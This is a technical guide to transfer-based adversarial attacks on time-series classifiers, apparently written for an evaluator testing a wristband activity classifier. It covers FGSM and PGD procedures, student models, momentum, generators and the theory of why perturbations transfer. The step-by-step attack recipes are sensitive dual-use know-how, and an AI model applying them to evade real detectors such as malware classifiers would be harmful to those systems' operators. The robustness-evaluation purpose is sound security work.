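*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes an attacker who has a public labelled dataset and knows which features the target uses, but has no contact with the target. Its main proxy is a set of boosted decision trees, and its conclusions also held when the proxy was a small neural network or logistic regression. Repeating a test with other proxies makes an evaluator less likely to mistake the effect of a poor proxy for robustness in the target.

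FGSM and PGD need gradients, so decision trees can't serve as the proxy. A small convolutional network is a reasonable first choice for the wristband. The subtitle of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers", suggests that training the proxy to resist attacks may also help. The evaluator should compare a proxy trained this way with an ordinary one at the same budget.

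The attacker must also guess how the target cuts and rescales the signal. If the proxy takes windows of 100 time steps and the target takes windows of 128, a perturbation computed for one window won't fit the other, so the attacker has to perturb a continuous stretch of the raw signal and let the target cut its own windows from it. At CERN, Fink and colleagues require the perturbation to be exactly zero in the padded part of the window, because those values don't come from a sensor.

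### Student models that copy the target

A mixed attacker, who can query the target for labels, can train a proxy to copy it. Early work on time series used this approach against a classifier that has no gradients, nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping (DTW).

DTW compares two series after stretching and compressing them in time to find the best match, so a slow walk can match a fast one. For series a and b, the lowest cost of matching them up to points i and j is

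D(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min[D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)].

The distance between the series is the square root of the last entry. With several channels, the classifier adds up the distances from all the channels. It then gives a new window the label of the closest training window. Since the output is a label copied from a stored example, an attacker has no gradient to use.

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, trained a small convolutional network, the student, to imitate the target. They used 42 single-channel datasets and did not train the student on the target's training data. In the black-box version, the target labelled half of each test set, and the student learned only from those labels. They then trained a second network to perturb windows so that the student would misclassify them. Finally, they tested the perturbed windows on the target,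 counting only those it had classified correctly before perturbation.

In the version with more access, the student also learned from the target's class probabilities. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't produce any, so Karim and colleagues took the distance to the closest training window of each class, reversed its sign and applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. If the closest "walking" window is at distance 2 and the closest "sitting" window is at distance 3, the probabilities are 73% and 27%.

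*Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* applied the same method to 18 datasets with between 2 and 28 channels. Adding up its results over all the datasets gives these numbers of successful perturbations:

| Target | With full access | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 3,018 | 245 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | 858 | 1,015 |

When the attack had full access to the convolutional network, it used the network's gradients and succeeded 12 times as often as it did through the student. Against DTW, both versions of the attack had to use a student, and the paper found no significant difference between them.

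The gap for the convolutional network overstates how much was lost in transfer, because the attacks had no common limit on perturbation size. On a dataset of handwritten characters, successes fell from 706 to 9, but the root-mean-square change was also about ten times smaller. The counts are also hard to convert into rates, because the paper describes an attack on half of each test set but reports 223 successes on a dataset where half the test set is 150 windows.

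### One step: FGSM

Both attacks use the loss, which is small when the proxy assigns a high probability to the true label and large when it assigns a low one. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is that probability. At p = 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at p = 0.1 it is 2.30. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

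FGSM computes the perturbation as

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here x is the window, y is its true label, f is the proxy and ε is the L∞ budget. The gradient ∇ₓL is a table of the same shape as x that shows how fast the loss rises as each reading increases. The sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. The attacker does the following:

1. Feed x to the proxy and compute the loss for y.
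2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every reading.
3. Take the sign of each entry and multiply it by ε.
4. Add the result to x and send the perturbed window to the target.

### Many steps: PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δₖ), y)), −ε, ε).

The index k counts the steps and α is the step size. The clip function replaces any value above ε with ε and any value below −ε with −ε. The attacker does the following:

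1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ₀ with every entry between −ε and ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from zero instead.
2. Compute the gradient at the perturbed window x + δₖ.
3. Move each reading by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every entry of the perturbation to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen number of steps, K, is complete, then send the window to the target.

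If a sensor has a limited range, the attacker also clips x + δ to that range, because an accelerometer with a maximum of 2 g, for example, can't output 2.05 g.

#### A window of two channels and three time steps

Take a budget of ε = 0.10 and a rescaled window with these readings and gradient:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, reading | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
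| Channel 2, reading | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Channel 2, gradient | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

FGSM's perturbation is (+0.10, −0.10, +0.10) for channel 1 and (−0.10, 0, +0.10) for channel 2. The perturbed readings are (0.30, 0.40, 0.00) and (−0.50, 0.00, 0.40). The third reading of channel 1 moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 40 times smaller. If the gradient stayed constant, the loss would rise by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, 0.10 × 1.72 = 0.172.

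In practice the gradient changes as the window moves. Suppose PGD takes four steps of α = 0.03 from a start at zero, and some of the signs change along the way:

| Reading | Signs of the gradient | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, step 1 | + + + + | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Channel 1, step 2 | − − − − | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
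| Channel 1, step 3 | + − − − | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Channel 2, step 1 | − − − − | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Channel 2, step 2 | 0 + + + | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Channel 2, step 3 | + + − + | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The first reading of channel 1 moves up four times, for a total change of 0.12, and clipping reduces the change to 0.10. The third reading of that channel ends up with a perturbation of the opposite sign from FGSM's, because its gradient changed sign after the first step. The perturbation's L2 norm is 0.213, compared with 0.224 for FGSM.

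#### Steps that are too short

With a random start, a reading's perturbation may begin at −ε and need to reach +ε, so the total length of the steps, α × K, should be at least 2ε.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked forecasting networks using ten steps of ε/10. In one white-box test on road-traffic data, FGSM raised the squared forecasting error by 85.88%, and BIM, which takes the ten steps from zero, matched that figure. PGD, which takes them from a random start, raised the error by only 59.57%, probably because ten steps of ε/10 can't move a perturbation that starts at −ε any further than zero. If every reading moves steadily in one direction from a random start, the average size of the final perturbation is only 0.75ε. An evaluator who used the same steps would underestimate PGD.

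### Choosing between FGSM and PGD

PGD and BIM are usually stronger than FGSM on the model that supplies the gradients. Baronov and colleagues compared FGSM with a ten-step version (iFGSM) on three time-series datasets and three architectures. The ten-step attack changed more labels in eight of the nine combinations. On a dataset of hand movements, FGSM changed 6.4% of a convolutional network's labels and iFGSM changed 98.9%. A single long step can overshoot the region where the label changes, while an attack that recomputes the gradient can turn towards it.

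This strength can be a disadvantage in a transfer test, because a longer search may exploit quirks of the proxy that the target doesn't share. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) offers this explanation for why FGSM transferred better than PGD in one of its results. The data are not time series. The target decides whether a program file is malware from 30 measurements of the file, such as its size and number of sections.

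The target was a random forest of 200 voting decision trees, with 88.2% accuracy on clean data. The proxy was a small neural network trained on the forest's labels, with 74.0% accuracy. FGSM succeeded against the forest more often than PGD at all eight budgets tested. At ε = 0.15, the success rate was 52.9% for FGSM and 43.7% for PGD. Alevcan and colleagues also divide each attack's success rate on the target by its success rate on the proxy. This ratio averaged 0.555 for FGSM and 0.465 for PGD.

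FGSM's advantage comes partly from its larger perturbations. PGD doesn't push every value to the limit, so the L2 norm of its perturbations was about 21% smaller on average. With FGSM at ε = 0.15 and PGD at ε = 0.20, the norms are nearly equal, and FGSM is still ahead by 52.9% to 45.2%.

The results don't show that PGD fitted the proxy too closely, though. If it had, it should have fooled the proxy more often than FGSM did. But dividing the success rates on the target by the published ratios gives a success rate on the proxy of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. This constant rate also conflicts with the paper's statement that success on the proxy rose with the budget. The evidence that FGSM transferred better in this one pairing is therefore stronger than the evidence for the paper's explanation.

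Using a single gradient step doesn't guarantee transfer either. In Su and colleagues' traffic test, FGSM perturbations raised the proxy's error by 85.88% but raised the error of three other networks by an average of only 0.17%.

For the wristband, the evaluator should run both attacks and report both results. If the perturbation overfits the proxy, running PGD with 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps would show success on the proxy continuing to rise with more steps while success on the target falls. The total distance αK should be the same in all four runs, so that a short run doesn't fail merely because it can't use the full budget.

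### Methods built to transfer better

#### Momentum

The momentum method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁.

Here gₖ is the gradient at step k, ‖gₖ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradient for one reading is 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 over three steps. The total after each step is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, so the third step still moves the reading up, where PGD would have moved it back down. Using the total is meant to ignore brief changes of direction that may be specific to the proxy.

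In Su and colleagues' comparison on time series, momentum gave little gain over BIM. On electricity-consumption data, transferred perturbations raised the squared error of other forecasting models by 4.14% with momentum, 3.72% with BIM and 4.39% with plain FGSM. On traffic data, all three methods raised it by 0.58%.

#### One perturbation for all overlapping windows

Su and colleagues' own method, MI-TGAM, uses momentum and requires a reading shared by overlapping windows to have the same perturbation in all of them. FGSM and PGD treat each window separately, so they may raise a reading in one window and lower the same reading in the next.

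For each time step, MI-TGAM adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain it, feeds the sum into the momentum formula, and takes one small step. It then clips the change to 10% of the reading's value. This limit would work poorly for an accelerometer, because a reading near zero could hardly change.

The tests used four forecasting networks, each serving in turn as the proxy for the other three. The table shows the average rise in squared error on the networks that supplied no gradients:

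| Data | MI-TGAM | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.48% | 4.31% |
| Electricity consumption | 7.99% | 4.39% |
| Road traffic | 2.09% | 0.58% |

Su and colleagues made the other methods obey the rule by picking one of their conflicting values at random for each time step, which put those methods at a disadvantage. In one traffic test without the rule, MI-TGAM still transferred better than FGSM, but the average rises were only 0.87% for MI-TGAM and 0.17% for FGSM. On the proxy, MI-TGAM was much weaker than FGSM, at 15.48% against 85.88%.

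These figures measure forecasting errors, and Su and colleagues leave classification to future work. The benefit may also be smaller for a classifier whose windows overlap less. The forecasters in their study take a new window at every time step, so most readings appear in 96 windows, whereas each reading appears in only two if the wristband's windows overlap by half.

#### Several proxies at once

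An attacker can also compute one perturbation from several proxies by summing their losses and following the gradient of the total. If a reading's gradient is 0.8 on one proxy and −0.3 on another, the sum is 0.5, so the attacker increases the reading. Su and colleagues trace this approach to 2017 work on images by Liu and colleagues.

The MI-TGAM results on the electricity-consumption data show why relying on a single proxy is risky. With a transformer network as the proxy, the perturbations raised that network's error by 55.6% but the error of the other three networks by only 4.11%. With a recurrent network as the proxy, they raised its error by 14.8% and that of the other three by 11.36%. Choosing the proxy with the largest increase in error would therefore have given an attacker the perturbations that transferred worst.

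Proxies that share an architecture and a training set may also share quirks, so the evaluator should vary both. The evaluator can estimate transfer before querying the target by computing the perturbation without one of the proxies and then testing it on that proxy.

#### Trained generators

A generator is a network that takes a window and outputs a perturbation. Training it takes time, but afterwards each perturbation needs only one pass through the generator and no gradients. Karim and colleagues used a generator against their student models.

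Baronov and colleagues' *GENADA* is a recent version for time-series classification. Its generator G produces

δ = ε · tanh(G(x)),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the perturbation always respects the budget. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator learns to make it output the wrong one of two labels. In the attack itself, the sign function replaces tanh, so that nearly every reading moves by the full ε. An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator repeatedly in smaller steps.

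The tests used three single-channel datasets with two classes each and budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. The table gives the share of windows whose label changed, which includes any changes that corrected an error:

| Data and target | FGSM | Ten-step FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use, recurrent network | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Power use, transformer | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
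| Power use, convolutional network | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| Hand movements, recurrent network | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Hand movements, transformer | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Hand movements, convolutional network | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry spectra, recurrent network | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry spectra, transformer | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
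| Strawberry spectra, convolutional network | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

A generator beat the ten-step attack in only three of the nine cases, so its main advantage is speed. The rates for generators are also optimistic, because each is the best result among several architectures, and an attacker who can't query the target can't know which one to pick.

None of these are transfer rates in the sense of the wristband test. Baronov and colleagues describe their attacker as having no access to the target's gradients, but training the generator requires gradients through the target. They also report that generators still work when their architecture differs from the target's, but this does not show that a generator trained on one classifier can attack another. Their second version learns from stored perturbations and needs no further gradients, but those perturbations were generated by running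 ten-step FGSM on the target. A transfer-only attacker could train a generator on a proxy instead, but *GENADA* gives no separate success rates for that case.

### How a failed attack shows

A low transfer rate can mean that the target is robust to the attack or that the attack has a fault. If success on the proxy levels off well below 100% as the perturbation budget grows, the fault lies in the attack code or the gradients. Otherwise, the evaluator should check the proxy's accuracy, the scaling and the timing.

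A proxy with low accuracy on clean inputs hasn't learned the task well, so its gradients are a poor guide to the target's. Its errors on clean windows also inflate the attack's measured success rate on the proxy. Alevcan and colleagues' proxy was wrong on 26% of clean inputs, so a good part of its 66% error rate under attack may be unrelated to the perturbations. The evaluator should record the proxy's clean accuracy and how often its labels agree with the target's. If agreement is low and the perturbations fool the target no more often than random noise does, the proxy is probably the cause.

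**Vanishing gradients.** A proxy can be so confident in the correct class that its loss rounds to zero. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a raw score, or logit, 20 higher than the other. The wrong class has a probability of about two in a billion, which 32-bit arithmetic can round away, making the gradient exactly zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, and PGD can't improve on its random start.

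*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found an image classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every input value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient. In the example, dividing by 10 reduces the gap to 2 and the probability of the right class to 88%, which leaves a usable gradient. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found losses below 10⁻⁸ on many of the images where attacks such as FGSM had failed, and warned against taking such failures as evidence of robustness.

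*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes a related problem in targeted attacks. Once the proxy is confident in the attacker's chosen label, the cross-entropy gradient becomes too small to keep increasing the logit margin, although a larger margin might transfer better. Counting exact zeros in the gradient doesn't reveal this problem as it does the first, but the loss levels off after a few steps.

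A perturbation can miss its intended budget if the proxy and target scale their inputs differently. Suppose one accelerometer axis has a standard deviation of 0.4 g in the target's training data and 0.8 g in the proxy's. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations on the proxy is 0.08 g, which is 0.2 standard deviations on the target, twice the budget. With the two values swapped, the attack would use only half its budget. The evaluator can find this error by converting each perturbation to physical units and checking the largest change. A unit error, such as giving data in g to a proxy trained on metres per second squared, is easier to spot because the proxy's accuracy on clean data collapses.

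A perturbation computed for one position in the signal may fail at another. If its sign alternates at every time step, a delay of one step flips its sign at every reading. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) found that a slight timing shift neutralised an attack on a radar classifier. To address this, it computes the perturbation over many randomly chosen positions so that it works regardless of position.

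Whether this matters depends on where the attacker acts. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) distinguishes attackers who alter the classifier's input directly, those who transmit a disturbance in step with the signal, and those who transmit it from another device without synchronisation. Malware on the phone that edits the wristband's stored windows has perfect timing, but a coil held near the wrist does not. Because every gradient depends on the complete window, an attacker disturbing a live signal would have to compute the perturbation from an earlier recording. The receiving hardware can also filter out rapid changes or round them to the nearest level it can record.

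The evaluator can measure this by delaying the perturbation one time step at a time and plotting the transfer rate against the delay. If the rate falls to that of random noise within a few steps, the attack threatens the wristband only when the attacker controls the timing.

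## Why a perturbation fools a model it was not made for

FGSM and PGD use only the proxy's gradients, so a perturbation transfers only if the changes that raise the proxy's loss also raise the target's. For two linear classifiers, simple arithmetic shows how similar they have to be. Transfer between neural networks has four main explanations, which overlap, and most of the evidence for them comes from work on images.

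### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. Let w_t(i) be the target's weight for reading i and w_s(i) the proxy's. The target gives the correct label as long as its score, Σ w_t(i) · x(i) plus a constant, is above zero. An FGSM step computed on the proxy lowers every reading that has a positive proxy weight by ε and raises every reading that has a negative one by ε. The target's score therefore falls by

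ε · Σ w_t(i) · sign(w_s(i)).

Where the two signs agree, the term is positive and the score falls. Where they differ, the term is negative and the score rises. The sizes of the proxy's weights drop out. If p is the share of the target's total weight, Σ|w_t(i)|, on which the signs agree, the fall is

ε · (2p − 1) · Σ|w_t(i)|.

A white-box attack has p = 1. At p = 0.5 the perturbation has no effect, and below 0.5 it makes the target more confident in the correct label.

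For example, if a window has 3 channels and 100 time steps, every target weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.1, each reading can move the score by 0.01. A white-box FGSM step then lowers the score by 300 × 0.01 = 3.0. If the proxy's signs agree with the target's on 60% of the readings in each channel, a step computed on the proxy lowers the score by 1.8 through the 180 readings that agree and raises it by 1.2 through the other 120, so the score falls by 0.6. If the score started at 0.5, the target's margin, both attacks change the label.

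The proxy is a poor copy of the target here, but the attack still works because the white-box shift is six times the margin. The two models only have to agree in sign on more than 175 of the 300 readings. Agreement on 174 would lower the score by 0.48 and leave the label unchanged. Random noise of the same size matches half the signs on average and typically shifts the score by 0.01 × √300, or 0.17, so it would change the label about once in 500 tries.

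Counting the readings on which the proxy's and target's weights have the same sign is enough to predict transfer only when the target's weights are equal in size. Suppose the signs match on 90 of 100 readings, where the target's weights have size 0.01, and differ on the other 10, where they have size 0.2. The sizes of the matching weights sum to 0.9 and those of the others to 2.0, so a perturbation meant to lower the target's score raises it.

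### Near-linear networks with similar weights

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced FGSM, that neural networks behave much like this example. If a score depends on n inputs with weights of average size m, an FGSM step can move it by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Networks consist largely of linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so share most of the signs of its weights.

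Goodfellow and colleagues tested the hypothesis that errors carry over between models because the models behave linearly. They computed perturbations of handwritten digits on a deep network, then gave the perturbed images to a linear classifier and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. When both the deep network and the linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. This fits the hypothesis, although the RBF network also matched the linear classifier 53.6% of the time and so is partly linear itself. They concluded that linear behaviour causes a significant share of the errors that carry over, but not all of them.

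Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow a different linear formula in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that a network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict version of the linear explanation, under which both images would lie in the same region. Transfer does not require exact linearity, however, because the loss can still rise over the whole distance between the two images while passing through many linear pieces.

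Some recent evidence is consistent with the weaker version. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, perturbations computed on a logistic regression, a linear model, succeeded against language-model classifiers at an average rate of 0.505, and those computed on boosted decision trees succeeded at 0.501. The paper says this doesn't prove a mechanism, but the result does show that a proxy can be much simpler than its target and still produce perturbations that fool it.

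### Shared adversarial directions

FGSM finds one perturbation per input, but many others may also fool the model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations raise a model's loss by a required amount. If that amount is a fraction α of the largest increase possible within an L2 budget, there are up to 1/α² such perturbations, as long as the input has that many dimensions.

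In the three-channel example, the FGSM perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.73 and a white-box effect of 3.0. A shift of 0.5 is enough to reach the decision boundary, so α is one sixth, and there are 36 mutually perpendicular perturbations of the same norm that are each just strong enough to reach it. The more such directions each model has, the more likely the two models' sets are to overlap.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many adversarial directions two models share, using digit images and perturbations of L2 norm up to 5. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the proxy, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the proxy in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. For two convolutional networks, which are closer to the models that read raw sensor windows, an average of 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred,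 although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

They also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. Moving from an image in the adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from it. A perturbation of norm 5 overshoots both boundaries, but it is a large change, with a root-mean-square of 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation that only just crossed the proxy's boundary would often stop short of the target's.

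*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), a study of single networks, orders perpendicular directions by their distance to the decision boundary. The distance grows with each added direction, fastest over the first few. A small perturbation can therefore reach the boundary in only a few of these directions, and the smaller it is, the less likely two models should be to share one.

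#### When two accurate models share nothing

The overlap isn't inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic one to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then changed two central pixels in each image so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two pixels, while the linear model can't use them. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but neither model's perturbations fooled the other.

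A sensor classifier could differ from its proxy in the same way. One might rely on whether acceleration and rotation rise together, and the other on the size of each signal separately. Tramèr and colleagues also note that if two models use separate sets of inputs, there is no reason to expect a perturbation made for one to affect the other. This would apply if the wristband's proxy and target relied on different sensors.

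Some perturbations need no proxy. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image of a 3 or a 7 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. When the classes differ on average, any accurate model is likely to use that difference. The same method should work less well on windows of walking data that start at random points in the stride, because the steps largely cancel out in the average.

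### Gradient alignment, target sensitivity and proxy smoothness

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, replaced the fixed weights of the linear case with gradients. Let g_t and g_s be the gradients of the target's and the proxy's losses at the same input, and θ the angle between them. If the loss is close to linear within an L2 budget ε, a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by

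ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ.

The length of g_t is the target's sensitivity, which limits the damage whatever proxy the attacker uses. The cosine measures the alignment between proxy and target, and equals the transferred effect as a share of the white-box effect. In the three-channel example, if the proxy's weights are also equal in size, the cosine is 0.2, which is the transferred effect of 0.6 divided by the white-box effect of 3.0.

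The third factor is how much the proxy's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, an attack can settle on a peak that exists only because of the particular training sample. A proxy with a smoother loss has fewer of these peaks.

Demontis and colleagues tested the three factors on images of 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each proxy on a separate 5,900, never queried the target, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each type of model, they compared a strongly regularised version with a weakly regularised one. Regularisation penalises large weights or other complexity during training. Attacks transferred better from the strongly regularised proxies, and the strongly regularised targets were harder to attack. Alignment correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred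 attack to its error under the white-box attack. Attacks transferred about as well from proxies trained on a fifth of their data as from those trained on all of it.

The same three factors also mattered for Android apps described by the presence or absence of thousands of features, so they have support outside images, though not yet on sensor windows. The sensitivity measure can only rank models of the same type. In the digit test, for example, the logistic regression with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable classifier.

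Decision trees have no gradients, so the formula doesn't cover them, but attacks transferred to them too. In one forest, Demontis and colleagues found a rule that separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and an attack crossed that threshold by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. A perturbation that changes every input has many chances to cross such a threshold. This may partly explain why FGSM, which moves nearly every value by the full ε, beat PGD against the random forest that Alevcan and colleagues attacked.

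#### Do robust models make better proxies?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs, is another way to make it smoother, but recent studies disagree about whether the resulting model is a better proxy. *Defense That Attacks* reports that perturbations from adversarially trained image models transfer better than those from ordinary ones. It explains this by saying that adversarially trained models rely on whole objects rather than local texture, and that most other models also use the object. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by robustness, drew one from each tenth of the ranking, and found no consistent link between robustness and transfer, with correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5.

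These results are compatible because the first study compares adversarially trained proxies with ordinary ones, while the second compares defended proxies with one another. Ten models are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

Transfer also depends on whether the target is robust. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that robust models can share weaknesses even when their architectures differ. Transfer can be weak between a robust model and an ordinary one, even if they have the same architecture. An evaluator who makes the wristband's classifier more robust should therefore retest it with a robust proxy, because an ordinary proxy may make it look safer than it is.

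### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the alignment between models to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every input. A feature is fragile if it is useful but not robust.

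On the wristband, a fragile feature might be a ripple of 0.01 g that is present when people climb stairs and absent when they walk on level ground. It helps the classifier, but a perturbation of about the same size can create or remove it. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, however small, so two networks trained on similar data will probably both learn the ripple and be misled by a perturbation that removes it.

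The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training image, for example of a cat, and choose another class, such as "dog".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a dog. To a person it still looks like a cat.
3. Label the image "dog", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

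When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a harder version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in normal images.

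To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed and relabelled using one network, a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. This is what the explanation predicts, although five architectures are a small sample.

The explanation doesn't cover every perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one model without transferring, and found that a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. A perturbation may therefore exploit either patterns in the data that other models also use or quirks of a single model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two may not be fully separate.

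#### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition causes adversarial examples, though they note that researchers still don't agree on the fundamental mechanism. A network in superposition represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so their representations overlap and a change in one partly registers as a change in others. An attacker can add up many of these small overlaps. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis could control robustness by changing the amount of superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only the reverse, that adversarial training changes superposition.

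Transfer depends largely on whether two networks arrange their features in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts. When all the features in the data were correlated, the networks arranged them similarly, and 98% of perturbations transferred. The rate was 33% when the features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. The paper also proves that if one network's internal arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, the two have the same optimal input perturbations.

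That proof fits a finding in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that attacks on a model's inputs transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representations do not. Two networks whose internal representations differ only by a rotation respond alike to a change in the input, but a change expressed in one network's internal coordinates has a different effect in the other.

Superposition and fragile features may be two descriptions of the same thing. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less overlap between them. On synthetic data, where the fragile features were known, the network dropped exactly those.

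### When the proxy shares the target's data

All of these explanations predict more transfer between models trained on the same data, and many studies of transfer use such models. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 attack methods and found that nearly all the evaluations used the same training data and labels for proxy and target. The exceptions include Szegedy and colleagues' original experiments. Jalwana and colleagues argue that an attacker with no knowledge of the target would have neither, so the published rates overstate the threat.

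To measure the effect, they collected about two million images from the web, trained proxies on subsets of them, and attacked networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then repeated the attack using ImageNet networks as proxies. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost:

| Proxies used together | Separate data, 25 classes | Shared data, 1,000 classes |
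|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGG networks | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Sharing data increased the damage by 4 to 14 points, but most of the damage remained without sharing. The proxies with separate data were also trained on far fewer classes, which could explain much of the gap in the table. With the first group of proxies, raising the number of classes from 2 to 25 increased the damage from 33.6 to 53.9 points with no shared data.

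Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment better isolates the effect of the training data. Transfer fell by more than three quarters when the target had trained on the half of the images that the proxy had not seen. Demontis and colleagues still found substantial transfer with separate training images, but they allowed larger perturbations. Separate data may reduce transfer most when the perturbation is barely strong enough.

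"Separate data" can also mean different things. Demontis and colleagues drew both training sets from one collection, which for the wristband would correspond to different recordings from the same device and the same group of people. Jalwana and colleagues used a different collection of similar photographs with matching class names. An attacker who has only a public dataset from another device, worn by other people on another part of the body, is in a weaker position than the attacker in either study. Baronov and colleagues advise training the proxy on the target's own training set, which assumes an attacker in a stronger position than any of these.

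### Why targeted attacks transfer less

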